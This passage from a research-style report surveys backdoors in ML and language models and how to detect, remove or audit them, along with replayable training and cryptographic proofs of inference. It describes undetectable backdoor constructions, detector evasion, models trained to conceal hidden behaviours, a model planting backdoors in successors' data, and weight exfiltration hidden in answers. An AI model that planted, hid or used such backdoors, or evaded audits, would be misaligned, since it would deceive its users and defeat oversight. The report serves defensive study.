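Each *gᵢ* is a fixed list of random numbers, and training adjusts only the *wᵢ*. In outline, the company chooses the *gᵢ* so that each one's product with a secret key *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term changes sign, and so does the decision. Without *k*, telling these *gᵢ* from ordinary random numbers is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography. The other construction relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which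 means detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

The company tampers only with the random numbers used in training. It can run the agreed training program on the agreed data, so a bank that replayed the training with the company's random numbers would get the same backdoored classifier.

Three later papers extended the idea to other models: *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

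| Result | Models it covers | Why an inspector can't detect the backdoor | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, first construction | Any classifier | Forging signatures is hard | The inspector must not see the weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, second and third | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard | The hidden layer has to stay random |
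| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors*, 2024 | Obfuscated networks and language models | Obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can see how it works | Far too slow for practical use, and honest models must be obfuscated too |
| Choudhary and colleagues, May 2026 | Ready-trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard | Accuracy falls by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, July 2026 | Deep networks with a random, fixed first layer | The weights are statistically almost the same as honest ones | The key makes different inputs look alike to the model, but doesn't produce a chosen answer |

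None of these results shows that someone can hide a backdoor this well in an ordinary language model. Training a language model changes all its weights many times, and the 2022 paper leaves open whether its white-box backdoors would survive even a little further training. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides, which makes the backdoor less useful but no easier to detect.

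The attack by Choudhary and colleagues adds random noise to the weights, and their guarantee also requires that the clean model used for comparison have the same kind of noise. A user with the original developer's signed hash would still notice that somebody had changed the file.

### Why poisoned data can't hide a cryptographic trigger

For attackers who can only poison data, there is a proof in the defender's favour. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose only influence is to decide which training examples get the malicious response. The argument goes like this:

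1. The attacker's training procedure takes examples with and without the trigger and produces a model that reacts to the trigger.
2. Anyone can use that model to tell whether an input contains the trigger, so the procedure has learned the trigger rule from the examples.
3. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.
4. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install.

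Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this argument. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when the rule was built on a lattice problem.

The proof has limited practical use because the defender in step 3 needs examples of triggered inputs and usually has none before an attack. Kaneko treats getting these examples as a separate problem. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors that a developer writes directly into the weights.

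### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. The methods build on an old technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and asks for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, then for the sum of the two answers, 27 + 23. The program never receives the request 20 + 30, so it doesn't matter if it would get that one wrong. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct.

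Similar methods provably neutralise backdoors when the correct answers nearly follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The defender doesn't need the weights, but must replace each question with random ones whose answers determine the original answer, and it is hard to see how to do that for a request to summarise a contract.

A more familiar but unreliable approach is to train the model further on clean data in the hope that the backdoor fades. The 2022 paper proves that a developer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in some models much more than in others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised training method that improved backdoor removal in tests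 and did not require knowledge of the trigger.

### What detectors have found

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three of the traces ordinary backdoors leave. First, a poisoned model tends to repeat parts of its poisoned training data, often including the trigger, when it receives only the special markers of its chat template. Second, the trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output unusually predictable. Third, part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need the exact phrase.

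The tests used models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. For backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms. Microsoft notes that the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code. A serious attacker would probably want that kind of backdoor.

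*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes another detector, which doesn't run the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of the trusted model it was fine-tuned from and those of a few clean fine-tuned versions, looking for a token to which the early layers have become unusually sensitive. For one model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It named a correct trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, each with under 400 million weights. But when the attacker's training also penalised the signal that the detector looks for, the detector failed on all eight models, and their backdoors worked as well as before.

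Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Certain patterns of internal activity identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing those patterns didn't always change the behaviour. Similarly, when Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Researchers can therefore find a trace of a backdoor without finding its mechanism, and deleting the trace may not disable the backdoor.

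An auditor normally doesn't know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or being loyal to a country, and extra training not to admit it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and could make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write varied texts for the tested model to continue, without examining the tested model's internals. Interpretability tools helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the three best tools that didn't examine internals, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time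 on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but the tool helped much less with models trained on examples of it.

These tools are worth using because they find real backdoors, but they can't certify that a model has none. A certificate would have to cover every possible input and every way of hiding a trigger, and the white-box proofs show that for some networks no efficient test can do that.

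### Traits that pass from one model to the next

Thompson's backdoor spread because each compiler built the next one. AI models now write code, training data and evaluations for later models, so a flaw might spread in a similar way. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists the risk that a model might deliberately plant biases or backdoors in its successors' training data. Traits can also pass from one model to another without anyone intending it.

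In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal, such as owls, and had it write data unrelated to animals. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes a typical version in which the prompt contains three numbers and asks for 30 more. The researchers filtered out any reference to the animal and trained a "student" model on the remaining data. The student came to prefer the same animal.

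This worked when teacher and student started as the same model, but not when they started from independent random weights. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. Let *J* describe how strongly each weight affects the output for some input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step of size η towards the teacher's output, using squared error, its weights change by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that change and the teacher's is

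Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never leads away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the calculation does not apply to it.

Later work found that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students on number lists and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no such preference:

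| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Typical rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models does occur, but it is much weaker in these tests. Results from other experiments differ on the conditions for transfer. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found no advantage from a shared starting point in its set-up. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is usually absent when training can change all the weights and can be strong when training changes them only in a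 restricted way. Tang and colleagues did see the effect in one small model when training could change all the weights. In *Subliminal Steering*, the basic method produced a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and it failed to pass on the more complex idea that AI is superior to humans.

Filtering the data offers limited protection. For one model family, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and 40–92% of the effect remained. Much of the preference evidently came from how often each number appeared, which a person reading the lists would hardly notice. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), evening out the visible number patterns that carried a trait had no measurable effect on transfer, while a wider ban cut transfer to 26%.

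### Where the comparison with Thompson fails

Thompson's compiler reproduced itself bit for bit, so its tenth descendant was as dangerous as its first. A trait passed between models may weaken with each generation because training is noisy, but these experiments tested only one step, from one teacher to one student. If each generation passed on half of a trait's strength, only 0.1% would remain after ten. Transfer was also strongest when teacher and student shared the same starting weights, and new generations of models often start from fresh random ones.

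Nobody has shown a trait that copies itself exactly from model to model. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* looked for something close to this in coding agents that rewrite their own programs. When the benchmark rewarded backdoored code, one model built a tool for writing it in one of two runs. But within the four generations tested, the agents didn't change their own code to include an instruction to plant backdoors.

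The greater danger may come when a developer repeatedly fine-tunes the same base model on text written by its earlier versions, which gives every teacher and student the same starting point. A student that picks up a trait will tend to put it into the data it writes, so the trait could persist without any code for copying it. This follows from the single-step experiments, but it still needs to be tested over many generations.

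### Whether a second model can act as a second compiler

Wheeler's test relies on an exact match, but two training runs don't produce identical weights even when nobody has tampered with them. The resulting models also answer many questions differently, so a mismatch between them doesn't suggest tampering.

A second model can still be useful if somebody first trains it to imitate the suspect model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wide range of other prompts and look for the ones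 where their internal activity differs most.

One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't trigger this, but they still stood out clearly among 518 groups of test prompts, so an auditor could have used them as a clue. For all eight backdoored models in the study, prompts containing the actual trigger differed far more than normal prompts did.

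The suspect models all had 7 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers had included a few groups of test prompts close to the triggers. The method became much less reliable when an attacker tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from it, but the researchers tested this on only that backdoor. The method also isn't expected to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, like a password, because no ordinary prompt comes close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result is "not a proof of absence".

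As with Wheeler's T, the second model doesn't have to be perfect, but it mustn't share the suspect's backdoor. That is harder to ensure for models than for compilers. Two unrelated companies may both collect text from the public web, and the same 250 poisoned documents could end up in both training sets. The imitation would then react to the trigger as the suspect does, and the comparison would show nothing unusual. A defender would therefore need a second model from a different maker, trained on different data.

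## Recomputing or proving a training run or a model's answer

A developer can publish a model's weights, training data and training program, but outsiders usually can't confirm that the data and program produced those weights. As Cesarano and Monperrus noted, retraining can't confirm this because honest runs give different weights, so users have to trust whoever signed the record of the run.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest letting anyone check the steps that always give the same output, such as preparing the data or converting files, by repeating them and comparing hashes. Only the training itself would then depend on a signed statement. Some newer projects make the training repeatable too.

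### Why the same calculation gives different results

Rounding makes a total depend on the order of the additions, as it did in the compiled models that hid a backdoor. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by an AI company in September 2025, gives an example with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Rounding removes the 0.1 in the first line. When the company added the same eight numbers in many random orders, it got 102 different totals.

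Thinking Machines found that a language model's outputs vary mainly because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A common explanation is that the GPU cores sharing a sum finish in an unpredictable order. This is mostly wrong for running language models, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time.

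The company gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The software always picked the most probable token, so every answer should have been the same, but there were 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

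*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs also change a model's answers. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows. So fixing the batch problem on one type of GPU doesn't help an auditor who has another type.

### Replaying parts of a training run

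Training is a long chain of steps. Each one takes the current weights and a batch of data and produces slightly different weights. An auditor who has the weights from before a step can repeat that step without repeating the whole run. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe an audit of this kind for a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model:

1. Before training, the two sides fix the starting weights, the settings and the data by recording their hashes.
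2. During training, the provider records a hash for every step and regularly saves a full checkpoint. This is a copy of the weights and everything else the next step depends on, such as the state of the random number generator.
3. At the end, the provider seals the record by handing over a hash that covers all of it.
4. Only then does the auditor draw random numbers to choose which steps to check.
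5. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, reruns the training from there, and compares the results with the record.

The provider has to seal its record of the computation before the steps to be checked are drawn at random. A provider who knew the selection in advance could do those steps honestly and cheat on the rest.

Suppose the provider has altered *m* of the *N* segments in a run. One random check misses them all with probability 1 − *m*/*N*. If the auditor makes *k* independent checks, all of them miss with probability (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*, so the chance of catching the provider is

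1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*

If a provider has altered 10 of 200 steps, an auditor who makes 10 random checks has about a 40% chance of finding at least one altered step. (Xia and colleagues never check the same step twice, which raises the chance to 40.9%.) The auditor would need 59 checks to reach 95%. If the provider has altered only one step, 10 checks have a 5% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires checking 190 of the 200 steps.

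Spot checks are therefore good at catching a provider who cheats to save money. A provider who skips half the steps has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting past 10 checks. Spot checks are much worse at catching a backdoor, because 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant one. Suppose an attacker secretly adds 250 documents to a run of 80,957 steps, and auditors check 1,000 steps at random. The auditors have a 95% chance of catching the attacker if each document goes into a different step, but only 27% if the attacker puts ten into each of 25 steps, and about 1% if all 250 go into one. Concentrating the documents may make the backdoor less effective, but the auditors can't count on that.

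Xia and colleagues try to raise the chance of selecting an altered step by checking unusual steps more often. The provider reports how well the model predicted the data at each step and how much its weights changed, and the auditor ranks the steps by these figures. In their tests, the group of unusual steps included 9 of 15 steps where the provider had altered the learning rate, which controls the size of each change, but only 1 of 15 where it had skipped the update. For the same chance of selecting an altered step, the audit took 49% less time than uniform sampling in one learning-rate case and 67% less in another. It took 38% more time in a case where the skipped updates all looked normal. The researchers set the number of checks knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

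### Getting two machines to agree

The last step of such an audit works best if an honest replay reproduces the recorded result exactly. Proof-of-learning, an earlier method from 2021, instead accepted a replay if its weights were close enough to the recorded ones. Other researchers then showed that a dishonest trainer could forge records that passed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that the forgeries exploited the tolerance the method needs for rounding differences in honest replays.

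Their own method removes these differences. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the model needs, then round after each layer. This usually gives both the same number, but if one GPU gets 0.2499 and another gets 0.2501, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.2 and 0.3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values close to a rounding boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

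With this record of rounding decisions, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual. For GPT-2, the trainer had to store about 20 MB of rounding decisions per step, although the auditor needed only around 20 of the decisions.

A dishonest trainer could choose the rounding directions to influence the model. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choice, because every model the trainer could produce this way comes from the agreed data and settings. That seems likely given how few rounding decisions the auditor copies, but they haven't proved it.

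Exact agreement also makes disputes easy to settle. If an auditor repeats the whole run and gets different final weights, the two sides compare their hashes from the middle of the run. If those match, the first difference came later; if not, it came earlier. They then repeat the comparison at the middle of the half that contains the first difference, and keep halving until they reach a single step. For a run of 80,957 steps, they need at most 17 comparisons to find the first step where they disagree. A judge then has to rerun only that step.

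*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) avoids the rounding record by making all hardware calculate the same way. Its software, RepOps, adds numbers in the same fixed order on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. It computes each random number from a seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how the machine divides the work. The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs either.

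The company Gensyn trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs for 29.5 days. It published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat a step on a single consumer GPU, or even an ordinary processor, and compare the result bit for bit. The main drawback is speed, since standard software would have processed about five times as many tokens per second on the same GPUs. The model also scores lower on benchmarks than the comparable OLMo 2 1B, partly because it was trained on a tenth as much text.

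One person's computer would take far too long to repeat all 80,957 steps, so the team wants many volunteers to check different steps. If honest volunteers eventually cover every step, an attacker can't hide poison in a single step, as was possible in the spot-check example.

The audit has a weak point because it uses the same proprietary software as the training, Gensyn's RepOps. If RepOps contained a backdoor, both would produce the same tampered result, just as two people who rebuild NixOS from the same tampered seed get the same infected files. An independent implementation of the same arithmetic would make the audit much stronger.

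### Checking an answer against a reference model

A provider can also cheat when it runs a finished model, for example by serving a more heavily quantised version than it advertises. A verifier who has the weights can check the answers by running them back through the model. This takes less computing than generating them, because the verifier can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once instead of one after another.

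*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that tolerates rounding differences. To choose a token, common serving software adds random noise to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier who knows the seed used to generate the noise can recreate it and should nearly always pick the same token. In experiments with honest providers, this happened for over 98% of tokens.

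Most honest mismatches are near-ties. If the verifier's totals are 7.31 for one token and 7.30 for another, a tiny rounding difference can reverse them. The test therefore measures the gap between the verifier's token and the provider's, which is 0.01 in this case and zero when the tokens match. It averages the gap over many tokens and compares the average with what honest machines produce. For two models with 8 billion weights, reliable detection took roughly this many tokens:

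| What the provider changed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Quantised the weights to 4 bits | 100–500 |
| Used the wrong seed | 100–500 |
| Stored the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 |

For a 30-billion-weight model, the standard version of the test missed a small change in the randomness setting when the honest providers used a mix of GPU types. It worked when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

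In a more sensitive version, the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each answer, and the verifier compares it with a record it computes itself. This version needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation. However, it shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could write the answer some other way and then run the model over it to produce the record.

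Both versions require the weights, so customers of a closed model can't use them. The main version also requires the seed. A customer of an open model who doesn't have the seed can ask the provider to always pick the most probable token, which involves no randomness. But a dishonest provider could recognise these requests and use the advertised model only for them.

The 2026 survey *From Models to Services* found that model equality testing is the only defence of this kind that customers can run without the provider's help. It compares a set of the provider's answers with answers from the reference weights. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected a range of changes with a median success rate of 77.4%. Customers of a closed model can only compare new answers with old ones from the same service, which may show that something changed but not whether the original model was the advertised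 one.

Any tolerance also leaves an attacker some room. An intruder who controls the server could smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers, through the choice between nearly tied tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports that in tests on four models, between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed even when the server was honest. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking answers against a trusted replay would slow such a theft at least 200-fold for one model.

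Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine the evidence from many answers, which catches some leaks that would be undetectable in any single answer. Some slower leaks still went undetected over 250 answers. These might be too slow to steal a whole model, but they could reveal a short secret, such as a password. If the server's and verifier's calculations matched to the last bit, the verifier would not need to allow for any differences, and a single wrong token would be evidence of a fault or an attack.

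### How a slow machine can check a fast one

A verifier who recomputes an answer needs the model's weights and a powerful computer. Cryptographic proofs can remove both requirements. In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Riad Wahby and colleagues proposed using such proofs against hardware Trojans. In their design, an untrusted advanced foundry makes a fast chip that does the calculation and produces a proof that the result is correct. A trusted factory with older equipment makes a slow chip that checks the proof. This is worthwhile only when checking the proof takes fewer resources than doing the whole calculation on the slow chip.

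Matrix multiplication, which is most of a language model's work, shows why checking can be cheaper. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers. To check a claimed result *C*, the verifier can choose a random list of *n* numbers, *r*, and test whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This takes only 3*n*² multiplications. If *n* is 4,096, that is about 1,365 times fewer than standard matrix multiplication needs. The calculation uses whole numbers and keeps only remainders after division by a large prime *p*. If even one entry of *C* is wrong, the test passes with probability at most 1/*p*, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime.

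The verifier in this example still has to read all three matrices. The sumcheck protocol, which many newer systems use, avoids most of that reading. Suppose the prover, the party that did the work, claims that a polynomial *g* with *n* variables adds up to *S* over all 2*ⁿ* ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1. The check goes like this:

1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, *g*₁(*X*). It is supposed to be the same sum with the first variable left open as *X*.
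2. The verifier checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *S*, then picks a random number *r*₁.
3. The prover now has to show that the sum with the first variable set to *r*₁ equals *g*₁(*r*₁). The two sides repeat the procedure for each remaining variable.
4. After *n* rounds, the verifier has to check only one value of *g*.

If *S* is wrong, the prover can pass the check in step 2 only by sending a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a random *r*₁ almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim to prove. Thirty rounds are enough to check a sum of a billion terms.

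*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) applies this to complete language models. The proof starts from the answer and works back through the layers to the prompt, turning a claim about each layer into a claim about the one before. The verifier needs only a short fingerprint of the weights instead of the weights themselves.

### What proofs cost in 2026

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues considered cryptographic proofs too slow for practical use. The proofs have since become much faster. The table compares the 2024 system zkLLM with Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the others from Solberg. The comparison is rough because the systems were tested on different hardware and proved different things.

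| System | Model | Proving speed | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB |

Sable needs one GPU to make the proof and one core of an ordinary processor to check it. The check takes 19 seconds for the model in the table. Proving an answer takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. At public prices, the proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, which is affordable for an occasional audit or an important decision but expensive for every chat message.

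These proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic, so Sable converts the model into an integer version. For the Qwen2.5 model, this version's most probable token matches the original's only 86.3% of the time. On two newer Qwen models, the integer versions' benchmark scores stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The proof covers only the integer version, so the provider has to serve that version to customers too. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves selected parts of models with up to 70 billion weights, similarly notes that proving a replay in exact arithmetic is not evidence that the provider ran the original model earlier.

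Sable also reveals a little about the weights with each proof, so it suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each of its proofs checks only one token. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that if rounding problems make some honest answers impossible to prove, the pattern of failures can reveal information about secret values inside the model. Secret weights also limit what the customer learns from a proof, since *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that a provider can produce valid proofs without doing as much work as the advertised model would require.

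Proving only part of a calculation takes less computation than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method in which the provider commits to all the values in a calculation and then reveals those along a path through the network. The customer can check the revealed values in about 12 milliseconds, but can miss an error elsewhere in the network.

Proofs of training are less advanced. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a network with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models with up to 13 billion weights. But according to Xia and colleagues, it proves properties of the final checkpoint, not that every training step was correct.

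### Correct training on poisoned data

Replays and proofs can show that a developer followed the agreed procedure, but not that the training data was clean. If the 250 poisoned documents are in the agreed dataset, every replay will match and the model will still have the backdoor. Xia and colleagues exclude this case from what their audit can detect. The xz attack exposed the same limitation in software, where rebuilding from a malicious release archive gave a perfect match.

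A replayable run makes the training data easier to investigate. Donaghy and colleagues point out that an auditor can be certain which data went into their model. Anyone who later finds suspicious behaviour can search that data for the cause. If the developer had trained on extra documents, at least one step would fail to replay.

The random numbers used in training need the same attention as the data, because a replay would also reproduce the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in them. Generating them all from one short seed, with a public method, would make such a backdoor much harder to hide because the developer couldn't choose the numbers individually. The developer could still try many seeds and keep the most convenient one, unless the seed came from a public draw held after everything else was fixed.
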